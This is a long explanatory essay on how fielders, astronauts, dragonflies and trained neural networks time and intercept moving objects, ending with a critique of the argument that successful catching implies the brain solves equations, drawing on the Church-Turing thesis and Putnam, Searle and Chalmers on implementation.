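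Jörges and López-Moliner call Earth's gravity a "strong prior". They assume the brain combines sensory information with an expectation from past experience, and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. In the standard calculation, the weight of each estimate is inversely proportional to the square of its spread. If the visual estimate of gravity is four times as spread out as the remembered one, the remembered one gets 16/17 of the weight, or 94 per cent.

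That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 running experiment by Aguado and López-Moliner, in which Earth's gravity had a weight of only 19 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the remembered value would be about twice as spread out as the seen one. The conditions may explain much of the difference, since those runners saw each ball for a long time, made hundreds of attempts and met only slight changes in gravity.

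### Where the brain deals with gravity

Indovina and colleagues scanned 17 people who watched a ball rise in front of a pictured building, bounce off a cornice and fall back. On some trials, the researchers reversed gravity, so that the ball sped up on the way up and slowed down on the way down. The volunteers pressed a button when they thought the ball would arrive. Their timing was correct only under normal gravity. Under reversed gravity, their errors matched those of an estimate that ignores acceleration.

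Normal gravity produced more activity in the insula and the temporoparietal junction, core parts of the cortex that processes balance signals from the inner ear. Cold water in the ears, which stimulates the balance organs, activated overlapping areas. But these areas also responded to normal gravity in a second task, in which people pressed the button after a randomly timed signal. They may therefore respond to natural-looking falls even when no prediction is needed.

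Interventions on the brain provide stronger evidence. Jörges and López-Moliner cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the temporoparietal junction made people worse at intercepting balls under normal gravity, but not under reversed gravity. Patients with damage near this region had a similar problem. The region evidently helps people time a fall, but it could do this without containing a value for g.

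Balance signals also affect which way people expect gravity to pull. Senot, Zago and colleagues (2012), in *When Up Is Down in 0g*, start from the finding that people respond slightly earlier to balls from above than to balls from below, however the balls actually move. They tested this bias on an aircraft whose arcing flight gives about 20 seconds of weightlessness after 20 seconds of increased gravity. Lacquaniti, Bosco and colleagues (2013), in *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans*, report that the bias reversed during weightlessness. They attribute the reversal to the inner ear, where the sudden loss of load produces the same signal as an upward pull.

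### Prediction in a dragonfly

A dragonfly has a tiny brain by comparison, but *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* reports that species that hunt from a perch catch their prey 83 to 97 per cent of the time. They fly towards where the prey is going to be, but that alone doesn't require prediction, since an animal can also get there by keeping the prey at a constant bearing. *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller* (Fabian, Sumner and colleagues, 2018) found that two kinds of fly use a rule of this sort, turning in proportion to how fast the direction to the prey changes.

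The better evidence for prediction in dragonflies comes from their head movements. Mischiati and colleagues (2015) tracked the head and body of dragonflies chasing prey and found that the head turned in advance to keep the prey in view, even as the body rotated. A head that only reacted to the prey's image would lag behind. They concluded that dragonflies use internal models of their own bodies and of the prey's motion, and that vision corrects for unexpected moves. The model of the prey could be very simple, such as an assumption that it will keep flying the way it is going.

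The dragonfly lines its body up with the prey's direction of flight and keeps the prey roughly overhead. Chance (2019), in *Strategies of dragonfly interception*, notes that the dragonfly holds a constant bearing only briefly, just before the capture.

### Simulation, stored constant or learned expectation

*Realizing the gravity of the simulation* (2024) uses the term "internal model of gravity" for whatever the nervous system does to predict how things move under gravity. At least three quite different mechanisms fit this definition.

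One is a simulation. Lacquaniti and colleagues write down equations that take a ball's height x and upward speed u and give their values a short time Δt later:

new height = x + uΔt − ½g(Δt)²

new speed = u − gΔt

A brain that repeated these steps until the ball reached the hand would compute the ball's height and speed at each step. Lacquaniti and colleagues, among the main supporters of the internal model, write that the brain "presumably does not solve the equations explicitly".

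The brain might instead store g as a constant. It would put this value into a timing rule, such as the time-to-contact formula above, and get the arrival time without computing the ball's path. The last possibility is a learned expectation, which needs no value of g. It could be an association between how a ball looks now and how soon such balls have arrived in the past, or a habit of responding a little sooner to things that come from above.

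The orbital results rule out a simulation that people reset to match the gravity they know they are in. They also count against the simplest habit, which is to use a first-order estimate and respond a fixed time earlier to balls from above. If people did that, the ball's speed should not have changed the error in orbit. The habit would also fail on Earth when the drop height varies, because a head start that works for a ball dropped from 1.6 metres would make a catcher about 54 milliseconds late for one dropped from 30 centimetres. But in experiments by Lacquaniti and Maioli, people's muscle activity stayed roughly in time with the ball's arrival when the height changed from trial to trial.

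Other results are hard to explain if people accurately simulate Earth's gravity. Le Séac'h and colleagues had 25 people press a button to swing a virtual racquet at balls from above or below. Participants pressed earlier for balls from above, but they did best with balls at constant speed, from either direction. If they were simulating Earth's gravity, they should have done best with balls that sped up on the way down and slowed down on the way up. Le Séac'h and colleagues suggest that participants tuned their timing to the middle of the range of accelerations, and that their model of gravity may amount to a small change in response delay. The result evidently depends on the task, because *Interception of vertically approaching objects* (Delle Monache, Paolocci and colleagues, 2023) found that 32 people did best under natural gravity when they intercepted balls that came only from above.

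A richer learned expectation is much harder to exclude. The ball in orbit that is 34 centimetres above the hand and moving at 0.7 metres per second would arrive in 0.2 seconds on Earth. A catcher would expect it in 0.2 seconds whether they remembered enough such falls, used the formula or ran the simulation. All three methods would lead to the same mistake in orbit, so we can't tell from the mistake which one the brain uses.

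Jörges and López-Moliner cite an experiment with a bouncing ball in which people's gaze matched where the ball would be under Earth's gravity. This suggests that, at least in that task, the brain predicts where the ball will be and not only when it will arrive. The brain could do this by simulating the ball's motion, but it could also have learned the positions from experience.

### Can current vision be enough?

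Ecological psychologists hold that the changing view contains enough information to guide action without a stored model. In 2007, Baurès and colleagues argued that people catching a falling ball can keep adjusting their timing to what they see until they make the catch. Supporters of the internal model reply that people always act on old information. Lacquaniti and colleagues put the delay between seeing and moving at about 110 to 200 milliseconds. A ball dropped from 1.6 metres falls about 90 centimetres in its last 200 milliseconds.

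The catcher has to extrapolate because of the delay, but doesn't necessarily have to account for gravity. A catcher who used the uncorrected first-order estimate would be 34 milliseconds late for that ball with a delay of 200 milliseconds, and 10 milliseconds late with a delay of 110. For a ball dropped from 30 centimetres, the errors would be 71 and 23 milliseconds. Vision alone may therefore be good enough for long drops and fast responses, but much less so for short drops.

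The astronauts' results are harder to explain by vision alone. The slowest ball was in view for over two seconds and moved at a constant speed, which people judge well, so a catcher guided only by vision should have learned to time the catch correctly.

People also seem to change methods. They time horizontally moving balls well from distance and speed alone. In one experiment by Zago and colleagues, people's timing of balls falling on a screen matched an estimate that ignored gravity, although people who had to punch a real ball behaved as if they expected it to accelerate. On flat screens, gravity seems to matter mainly when the scene gives a sense of scale or part of the path is hidden. In Aguado and López-Moliner's experiment, Earth's gravity also had more influence on button presses made after the ball had disappeared.

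People also use regularities other than gravity when they can't see the ball. In a 2018 experiment that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes, people watched a ball move in a straight line behind an obstacle and pressed a button when they expected it to reappear. They were much more accurate when the visible part of the path was exactly as long as the hidden part, because they could wait for as long as they had watched the ball. Their timing was worse when the visible part was longer, even though they had more time to judge the ball's speed.

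## A simulated catcher that solves for the best run

A simulated catcher that has only an internal model can run in a way that fits the catching rules, even though the model and the rules look like rival explanations. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated catcher that contains a model of the ball's flight and no rule about angles. It chooses its movements by optimal control, a branch of mathematics for finding the course of action with the lowest total penalty. On an ordinary fly ball, its run satisfied all four of the best-known catching heuristics at once.

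### What the catcher computes

The simulation describes each moment with 13 numbers: the ball's position and velocity in three dimensions, the catcher's position and velocity on the ground, and the direction of the catcher's gaze. The catcher acts by pushing its body in some direction and turning its gaze. Belousov and colleagues fitted the catcher's strength to Usain Bolt's sprint times and made it slower when running backwards.

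The catcher gets only noisy readings of the ball's position. The noise grows with the ball's distance and with its angle from the centre of the catcher's gaze. The catcher therefore keeps a belief, which consists of a best estimate and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

The extended Kalman filter updates the belief at every time step. It uses the equations of motion to carry the old estimate forward, which adds some uncertainty because the simulated ball can stray from a perfect parabola. It then combines this estimate with the new reading, weighting each by its reliability, as in the strong-prior account of gravity. If the predicted distance to the ball is 10 metres, with a spread of 0.4 metres, and the reading is 10.5 metres, with a spread of 0.2 metres, the new estimate is 10.4 metres, with a spread of about 0.18 metres.

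To compare possible runs, the catcher adds up four costs:

- the squared distance between where it expects itself and the ball to be at the end of the flight
- its uncertainty at that moment
- its uncertainty at every moment before then
- the effort of running and of turning its gaze

The final distance and the final uncertainty together serve as a proxy for the probability of a miss. The running total of uncertainty gives the catcher a reason to look at the ball.

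At each step the catcher searches for the sequence of pushes and gaze shifts with the lowest total cost from now until the ball lands. To keep the search manageable, it assumes that future readings will match its expectations, which makes its runs slightly worse than the true optimum. It carries out only the first action in the plan, takes a new reading, updates its belief and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. If the catcher plans ten times per second, it makes about 30 plans during a three-second flight. Belousov and colleagues simulated reaction time by delaying the readings.

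This is explicit equation-solving, with the ball's speed and its expected landing point among the intermediate variables.

### When the four rules appear

Belousov and colleagues recreated a setting from the 2006 experiment by McLeod, Reed and Dienes, in which a ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the fielder started about 6 metres from the landing point. The tangent of the catcher's angle of gaze rose at a steady rate, as in Chapman's rule. The bearing angle stayed constant to within 5 degrees. The catcher's gaze turned sideways roughly as the generalised optical rule predicts, and the ball's image followed a nearly straight line. The fit was about as close as in the human experiments, and it held when they doubled all the distances. The same run satisfied all four rules, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

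Chapman's derivation explains part of this agreement. A fielder who runs at a constant speed and arrives exactly on time sees the tangent rise steadily. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) shows when such a run is optimal. The agent in that paper is given the target's future motion and chooses its whole path in advance. If it is penalized only for its own speed and for ending up away from the target, the best policy is to head straight for the target's final position at a constant speed. So a catcher that predicts the landing point and wastes no effort will tend to keep the image moving steadily, even if it never uses the image. The match is only approximate for Belousov's catcher, which is penalized for force instead of speed.

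When the ball flew so far over the catcher's head that running backwards was too slow, the catcher turned away, sprinted, and looked back at the ball once it was close to the landing point. Its uncertainty grew while it wasn't looking and shrank when it looked again. None of the four rules described this run, even in the last moments, when the catcher was watching the ball. Good outfielders and American football players also turn their backs on long balls, and rules that need the ball in view can't explain how they do it.

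Belousov and colleagues used the same long-ball setting, in which the catcher had to cover about 14 metres in three seconds. They varied the ball's unpredictability relative to the noise in the catcher's view, and the reaction delay relative to the flight time, and counted how often the catcher turned towards the ball.

| Ball's flight | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Turns to the ball early and watches it to the end | Runs flat out to the predicted spot |
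| Unpredictable | Alternates between running and looking | Misses when both are large enough |

For an outfielder with three seconds to make the catch, a delay of 200 milliseconds is short in this sense, about 7 per cent of the flight. For the catcher behind home plate, who has a fraction of a second, the same delay is long. Belousov and colleagues describe the policy as switching between reacting and predicting. The switch is in how the simulated catcher runs, while the program always follows the same procedure of updating its belief, planning and taking the first step.

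The best run also depends on what the agent is penalized for. When Vastola and Rajan penalized their agent for every moment it spent away from the target, the best policy shifted from predicting towards chasing. If this penalty is high, their solution is close to a simple rule for most of the run. The agent matches the target's velocity and adds a speed equal to the remaining gap divided by a fixed time. An agent could store that rule and follow it without solving for the best run.

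### Positions or angles

Höfer and colleagues included Belousov's catcher in the simulations comparing predictive catchers with followers of Chapman's rule. They call the predictive approach Cartesian control because it uses the positions and velocities of the ball and the catcher, while angular control uses only the angles at which the catcher sees the ball. The simulated balls left the bat at 20 to 40 metres per second, and the catchers started up to 15 metres from the landing point.

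With no disturbances, catchers of both kinds ended up almost exactly where the ball landed. Like the other predictive catchers, Belousov's coped with random noise but not with unexpected drag, because it models the flight as a parabola. Catchers whose models included drag went wrong when the ball had none. Under the worst combination of disturbances, both kinds did about equally badly.

Höfer and colleagues also proved that the angular quantities in Chapman's rule aren't enough on their own to predict what the catcher will see next. Two balls can appear at the same angle while one image rises faster than the other, so the angle alone doesn't determine where the image will go. The same is true of the angle's speed or acceleration alone. A system that steers by one of these quantities would need more information, such as the ball's position and velocity, to simulate the flight.

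### How a solution becomes a stored rule

A small example shows how solving can turn into a rule. Suppose that a catcher is x metres from a target and can move by u metres at each step, so that

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

Each step costs x² for being away from the target and u² for the effort, and the catcher wants the lowest total over a long run. Write the lowest possible total from a distance x as Px², where P is a number still to be found. The best move now must minimise the cost of this step plus the lowest cost from wherever the move leads:

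Px² = minimum over u of [x² + u² + P(x + u)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Px/(1 + P). Putting this back into the equation gives P² = P + 1, so P is about 1.618 and the best move is

u = −0.618x

This equation needs solving only once. After that, a catcher that stores the number 0.618 needs only one multiplication per step, of the remaining distance by 0.618, to find how far to move. From 10 metres away, it moves 6.18 metres, then 2.36, then 0.90. A catcher that planned afresh at every step, as Belousov's does, would make practically the same moves. Planning one step ahead gives a factor of 0.5, two steps 0.6, and four 0.618.

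The stored rule is both a heuristic and the exact solution of an optimal-control problem. An optimal policy can therefore also be a rule of thumb, and someone who watches only how the two catchers move can't tell them apart.

If the penalty on effort is four times as large, the equation becomes P² = P + 4, so P is about 2.56 and the best factor, 1/P, falls to about 0.39. From a distance of 10 metres, a catcher that solves the problem again with the new penalty moves 3.90 metres, but one that has only the stored rule still moves 6.18. Over the whole run, the total penalty is 296 for the stored rule and 256 for the new solution.

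Only some changes would separate the two catchers. If someone moves both of them 5 metres off course, they respond identically, because the best factor doesn't depend on where they are. The change has to affect something that went into calculating the factor, such as the penalty on effort or how far a push moves the catcher. The solver also has to use the new value. One that still uses the old penalty will make the old moves, so a failure to adjust, like the astronauts' in orbit, doesn't prove that a system is using a stored rule.

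Successful adjustment can also mislead. A larger rule could match the solver at every cost by storing a different factor for each, and a stored factor could change with practice. It is therefore more informative to test the system in new conditions and look at its first few attempts.

Real controllers can combine solving with stored rules. One of the predictive catchers that Höfer and colleagues tested, a linear-quadratic Gaussian controller, solves an equation for its factors before the ball is in the air and stores them. During the flight, it estimates the positions and velocities, works out the time left, and multiplies the gaps between ball and catcher by the factors stored for that moment. For a ball without drag, the controller finds the time left by solving the equation for the ball's height.

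### What an optimality result leaves open

Belousov and colleagues describe their account as a "computational level explanation", the top level of Marr's scheme. It explains why a steady image and a steady bearing suit the task, and why a fielder should abandon them when the ball is hit long. It leaves open whether a brain plans the run, stores the finished rule or does some of each. Some theorems do let us infer an internal model from what an agent can do, but only if the agent succeeds at a wide range of goals, which is much more than catching one kind of ball.

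The long ball comes closest to evidence for prediction, because a fielder who looks away needs something else to guide the run. Belousov and colleagues argue that only an internal model can explain how their catcher's policy relies on beliefs about the future. This is true of their program, because they built the model into it. A person might not need such a model, and could perhaps remember the ball's direction, sprint that way and correct after looking back.

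The same caution applies to evidence for the rules. *Reversals in Movement Direction in Locomotor Interception of Uniformly Moving Targets* treats a nearly constant angle as only circumstantial evidence that a person is trying to keep it constant. Such a result doesn't show how the angle came to be constant or how the person would restore it after a disturbance. Belousov's catcher, for example, keeps the bearing angle nearly constant even though that isn't its goal.

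### Networks trained to intercept

Researchers have examined the inner workings of several artificial systems that learned to catch or intercept, mostly in simplified tasks. The easiest to interpret is a policy that Höfer and colleagues trained on a strip of 18 camera pixels. It multiplies each pixel's changes by a weight and adds up the results to decide whether to accelerate forwards or backwards. An automatic search kept the weights that brought the catcher closest to the ball, and the best policy missed by about 3 centimetres on average. In the part of the image where the ball appeared, its weights almost perfectly matched those of a policy the team had built to follow Chapman's rule.

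They conclude that the rule is optimal when there is no rapid noise. The training shows that a general search can find the rule, but not that it would find the rule rather than prediction if both were possible. The search could not have found their Cartesian controllers, because the factors in those controllers change as the ball gets closer, and a policy with fixed weights can't implement that.

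Changing the conditions has exposed unexpected rules in networks that play Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a network that completely outplayed the computer opponent but couldn't return the ball once the opponent was invisible. This suggests that the network was using the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball, as a guide to where the ball was. Maps of which parts of the screen affected the network's decisions had marked the opponent as important, but that could also have meant that the network was aiming past it. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) similarly found that networks trained against an opponent that always followed the ball played no better than chance against one that followed it only part of the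 time.

*Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables* (Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri, 2022) used a version of Pong in which the ball disappears behind a block before it reaches the paddle. The researchers trained several hundred recurrent networks, which have a memory because their activations are fed back in at the next time step. Some had to learn only where to put the paddle, while others also had to report the ball's position as it moved, in some cases while it was hidden. Both kinds learned the task. Those trained only to intercept learned what the researchers call an "automatized" function that maps the view to the paddle position.

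The researchers then compared the networks' errors with those of 12 people and two monkeys. A network's overall accuracy explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in how closely its errors resembled the people's. The accuracy of a linear probe in reading the hidden ball's position from the network's activations explained 36 per cent. In the networks that tracked the hidden ball, the probes could also read its velocity, although the networks had not been trained to output it. A network that simulates the ball step by step needs the velocity to work out the next position.

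Even so, similar errors are weak evidence about the procedure. Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025), in *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, point out that behaviour alone can't strongly distinguish these kinds of network. They recorded 1,889 neurons while two monkeys played the game. They could read the ball's position from the neurons' activity with the same linear probe whether the ball was visible or hidden. Among 192 networks, those that tracked the hidden ball better also had activity more like the monkeys'.

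About a quarter of a second into a trial, a probe could already read from the monkeys' neurons where the ball would end up, whereas in all the networks this information built up gradually. The monkeys may predict the end point early and then refine the prediction by simulating the ball. But when the researchers read only the ball's position and velocity from the neurons and calculated the end point from those, the result was almost as accurate. The neurons may therefore have encoded only position and velocity, and the probe may have calculated the end point from them.

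A network can also learn a simple-looking rule that nobody designed. Malik, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Larval Zebrafish Hunting using Deep Reinforcement Learning Trained RNN Agents*, trained recurrent networks to hunt in a simulated pond, rewarding captures and penalising effort. With each burst of swimming, the trained agent roughly halved the angle between its heading and the prey, as real larvae do. This has the same form as the rule u = −0.618x, with a factor of about 0.5. The agent never saw data from real fish, so the match suggests that halving is a good policy under these rewards and penalties. But this analysis describes behaviour, and a network that computed the best turn afresh each time could produce the same pattern.

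Redman, Dinc and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive pursuit emerges in high-dimensional recurrent neural networks*, went further by deleting units from their networks. The networks steered an agent after a moving target in a square arena one metre wide, and training penalised only the distance between the two at the end. The networks received both starting positions and then only the target's velocity, so they had to keep track of both positions. The activity of about 36 per cent of units depended on the target's direction from the agent. Deleting these units impaired pursuit much more than deleting the same number at random.

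To test whether the networks predicted the target's movement, Redman and colleagues compared each one with a simple chaser that always headed for the target's current position at the network's speed. When the target followed one of a few familiar routes, the networks took shortcuts and typically finished 1.8 centimetres from it, while the chaser finished 7.7 centimetres away. On irregular routes the gap was much smaller, with the networks finishing 5.4 centimetres away and the chaser 6.2. The networks were therefore using regularities in the target's movement, and networks trained only on irregular routes took fewer shortcuts on the familiar ones.

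Redman and colleagues also trained networks with restricted connections, which limited how many independent patterns of activity the units could pass to one another. Even heavily restricted networks pursued the target well. They represented where the target was relative to the agent but showed no sign of anticipating its route. Only the less restricted networks anticipated the route, and only they also represented where the agent and target were in the arena. Networks with the same task and training objective thus represented different intermediate variables, and we can't tell which ones a network uses from its success at the task. Deleting units shows that a network depends on them, but not what it calculates from them. A more precise test would be to shift the target position that the units encode by a known amount and check whether the agent changes course to match.

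## The argument that brain activity must map onto equation-solving

The experiments on catching treat the fielder's method as something to find out by observation. lisper's argument in the Hacker News thread would settle part of the question without any. Restated for the ball instead of the limbs, it has three steps:

1. When a fielder makes a catch, the run solves the equations of the ball's flight, because it ends where they say the ball comes down.
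2. Something in the fielder's brain produces the run.
3. So something in the fielder's brain maps onto solving the equations.

### Testing the steps

"Solving" an equation can mean satisfying it or working out what satisfies it. If we ignore drag, a ball satisfies the projectile equations throughout its flight without working anything out. The fielder's run solves them only in the sense that it ends in the right place, to within the roughly 2 metres that a lunge can cover. On that reading, the argument's first step is true but weak, because many different runs end in the same place, including a sprint followed by a wait.

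The second step leaves out the ball. A physicist who knows the launch speed and angle can look away and still name the landing point. A fielder who follows Chapman's rule has to keep watching, because the ball's flight keeps supplying information that the fielder never calculates. It therefore takes the fielder and the flying ball together to get from a launch speed and angle to a landing place. The fielder's brain alone turns a changing view into changes of pace, which is a different function. (A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with one output.)

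Suppose we count the fielder and the ball as one system anyway. That system and the physicist then pair each launch with the same place, so their outputs map onto each other. But the argument's conclusion is about solving, which is a process with intermediate variables, and a mapping between outputs doesn't guarantee a mapping between intermediate variables.

Two fly balls show how this argument can fail. The ball in the earlier example, with a horizontal speed of 15 metres per second and an upward speed of 20, stays up for 4.08 seconds and lands 61.2 metres away. A second ball with the same horizontal speed but an upward speed of 15 stays up for 3.06 seconds and lands 45.9 metres away. For a fielder already standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the angle of gaze rises by 0.327 per second in both cases, because the rate depends only on gravity and the horizontal speed. A very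 simple fielder whose only internal quantity is this rate would be in the same state for both balls, and would correctly stay put. But the flight times differ by about a second, and no mapping can turn one state into two flight times, so nothing in this fielder corresponds to the physicist's T.

A real brain holds far more than one number, and some other part of it might track the flight time, but catching the ball doesn't guarantee that any part does.

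lisper thought that the only alternative to a mapping was coincidence, but Chapman's rule is another, since it reliably brings the fielder to the ball.

### What the Church-Turing thesis says

lisper also made a bolder claim. If a brain got the same results as the mathematics without mapping onto mathematics in any way, this would refute the Church-Turing thesis, one of the foundations of computer science.

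The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that the thesis is about "effective" methods. An effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions and reaches its result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry it out with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following fixed instructions. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute any function whose values can be found by an effective method.

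The Church-Turing thesis is about which functions can be computed, and it leaves open the steps a system takes to compute them. Alonzo Church, who reached the thesis independently in the 1930s, defined his functions by repeated substitution, with no tape or machine. His steps look nothing like Turing's, yet the two definitions pick out the same functions. Many people regard this agreement as strong evidence for the thesis.

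Computer scientists now often apply the thesis to algorithms of every kind, but this version isn't about the steps either. An ordinary Turing machine works serially, so it can't perform the basic step of a system whose cells all update at once, but it can still calculate what that system will do. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make a similar point about recursive functions, another of the equivalent definitions of computability from the 1930s. They regard recursive functions as a mathematical way of capturing which functions are computable, not as models of how a system computes.

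Refuting the thesis would require an effective method for a function that no Turing machine can compute. A computer can calculate the landing distance, v² sin 2θ / g, to any desired precision, so the function is computable whether the fielder gets to the ball by Chapman's rule, memory or luck. A catcher whose brain activity did not map onto equation-solving would therefore not refute the thesis.

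Later in the thread, lisper said that refuting the thesis would mean finding a physical phenomenon that mathematics can't describe. But mathematics can describe functions that no Turing machine can compute. One such function takes a number n and gives 1 if the nth Turing machine eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that could compute it. The machine takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third and so on, and so finishes infinitely many steps within two moments. It would refute the idea that Turing machines can match every conceivable machine, but not Church and Turing's own claim, which concerns what a person can do by rote.

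Whether a Turing machine can simulate every real physical system, to any chosen accuracy, is an open question. Even if it can simulate a brain, we can't conclude that the brain works by computing. *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that computers can also model rivers and planetary systems, but that is no reason to think a river computes anything. The philosopher Jack Copeland coined the term "Church-Turing fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that the Church-Turing thesis implies a computational theory of the mind. The mistake is easy to make, and the blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* describes its author's astonishment at finding a perfect example in the author's own encyclopedia entry.

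### Mappings that come too cheaply

A defender of the argument could require only that the brain's states map onto the steps of a calculation in some way, however odd. Such a mapping is easy to find, but one can also be found for a rock, so finding one wouldn't show that the brain is solving equations.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued this in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). His subject was implementation, the relation between a physical system and an algorithm it is said to carry out. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the construction. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B.

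Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam divides the seven minutes into seven intervals and groups together all the states that the rock passes through in each one. He then matches the groups with the automaton's states:

| Interval starting at | Group of rock states | Automaton state |
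|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | A |
| 12:03 | s4 | B |
| 12:04 | s5 | A |
| 12:05 | s6 | B |
| 12:06 | s7 | A |

Let "a" mean that the rock is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "b" that it is in s2, s4 or s6. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton's rule requires. For a different automaton, Putnam would only have to change the labels.

The same method can map the rock onto solving the projectile equations. The step-by-step simulation described earlier calculates a ball's height and speed every hundredth of a second. We can divide a few seconds of the rock's existence into hundredths of a second and label each one with the height and speed the simulation gives for that moment. Nobody could use this rock to find out where a ball will land, because someone would have to run the simulation first to know what to write on the labels. Copeland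 objects to Putnam's mappings on these grounds. People use computers to get answers they don't already have, and a mapping constructed after the fact can't provide them.

*Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) gives the best-known version of the problem. Searle argued that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle thought a tighter definition could probably block this result. His deeper complaint was that something counts as a 0 or a 1 only because an observer treats it as one, unlike a physical feature such as mass. In his view, therefore, no fact about the brain itself could make it a computer.

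Nobody can relabel a system's inputs and outputs as freely as its internal states, so a rock doesn't implement an automaton that has to respond to inputs. But Putnam also argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares them, a claim more relevant to the fielder. Chalmers illustrates what is wrong with this claim by comparing two machines. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other tests exhaustively whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If Putnam is right, the first machine implements the prime test.

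By the same reasoning, a fielder who always reached the ball would be solving the projectile equations, following Chapman's rule, and using every other method that leads to the same place. lisper's conclusion would be true of that fielder, but we would learn nothing from it about how the fielder's brain works.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers argues that implementation depends on what a system would do, not only on what it did. The labels on the rock describe one stretch of its history. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that has no label. An automaton's rule also covers states that don't come up on a particular run. A system that implements the automaton must have counterparts for those states too, and each counterpart must be one that would lead to the right next state.

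Chalmers then shows that this requirement isn't enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Combinations of clock and dial states can stand in for every state of any automaton without inputs, including those that never occur. If the automaton has inputs, the system also needs a memory that records them. With a dial and such a memory, the machine that always outputs zero does implement the prime test, even by the stricter standard. Chalmers calls this result "quite counterintuitive".

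His solution is to describe the state of a computation as a list of components, since most interesting computations involve several variables, and to require each component to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must produce the right next state from any combination of values, even one that never occurs. A system could still meet these requirements trivially if every part kept a complete record of the previous state of all the parts. But with three parts, the records would triple in length at every step, and the system would soon outgrow the known universe. After 100 steps, the records would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length.

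This makes the claim about the fielder's brain testable. If the brain simulates the flight in steps of a hundredth of a second, using the update equations for height and speed given earlier, one part of it must hold the ball's height and another its upward speed. Raising the stored speed by 1 metre per second without changing the stored height should then make the next height 1 centimetre higher than it would otherwise be, and the next speed 1 metre per second higher. The rock would fail this test, and the test can't be run on the simple fielder, who has only one internal quantity. By this standard, a successful catch isn't enough to establish that the brain solves the equations, so the mapping argument works only if the standard is loose enough for a rock to meet it.

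Chalmers admits that his standard is imperfect. It still accepts the impossibly large, contrived systems that he thinks don't really implement the computation. It may also exclude genuine cases, such as a computer with virtual memory, which can keep the same variable in different places at different times. Variables spread across many units of a neural network raise a similar problem. Causal abstraction handles this by translating the network's activations before looking for separate variables, but a 2025 theorem shows that an unrestricted translation allows the trivial mappings again.

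Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a different restriction, that the physical states grouped under one label must resemble one another. The rock's states at 12:00 and 12:02 need not do so in any relevant way. Chalmers had already doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes the appeal to what a system would have done and defends a weaker version of Putnam's result. He argues that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run. He is arguing against the idea that mental states are computational states. A single trace is not enough to tell which method a fielder uses, because two methods that agree on one ball can differ on the next.

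### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

The mapping argument conflates fitting a rule with being guided by it, which W. V. Quine distinguished in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly, but it is guided by the rule only if the person knows the rule and can state it. Quine was writing about grammar, where two sets of rules can allow exactly the same sentences, so a speaker whose sentences fit one set also fits the other. Linguists who followed Noam Chomsky wanted to say that speakers unconsciously follow one of them, and Quine asked what evidence could decide which.

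Quine's standard for guidance is too strict to help much with fielders. Fielders can't state Chapman's rule or the projectile equations, so by his standard neither guides them, and we still don't know what does.

Gareth Evans proposed a middle way in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates (such as "is bald"), which combine into 100 sentences. One person could understand it by having 100 separate abilities, one for each sentence. Another could have one piece of knowledge for each of the 20 words, plus a rule for combining them. Both would understand the same sentences, but Evans pointed out that they would learn and forget differently. The person who knew the separate words could understand a new combination of familiar ones, but forgetting one name would mean losing all ten sentences containing it. The person with 100 separate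 abilities could lose any one of them and keep the rest.

For Evans, a person tacitly knows the rule for a word if a single internal state causes the person's understanding of every sentence containing that word. Martin Davies generalized this, notably in *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987). He required that wherever a theory derives several results from the same premise, a person who tacitly knows the theory must have one state that helps cause all the corresponding behaviour.

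This gives a way to test whether a fielder tacitly knows the projectile equations, even though fielders describe their own methods wrongly. Flight time and landing distance are both inversely proportional to g. If a person uses a single stored value of g for both judgements, then raising it by 10 per cent should make them expect the ball to land about 9 per cent sooner and about 9 per cent closer to the bat, given the same launch speed and angle. If only one judgement shifted, the person would seem to have a separate habit for each.

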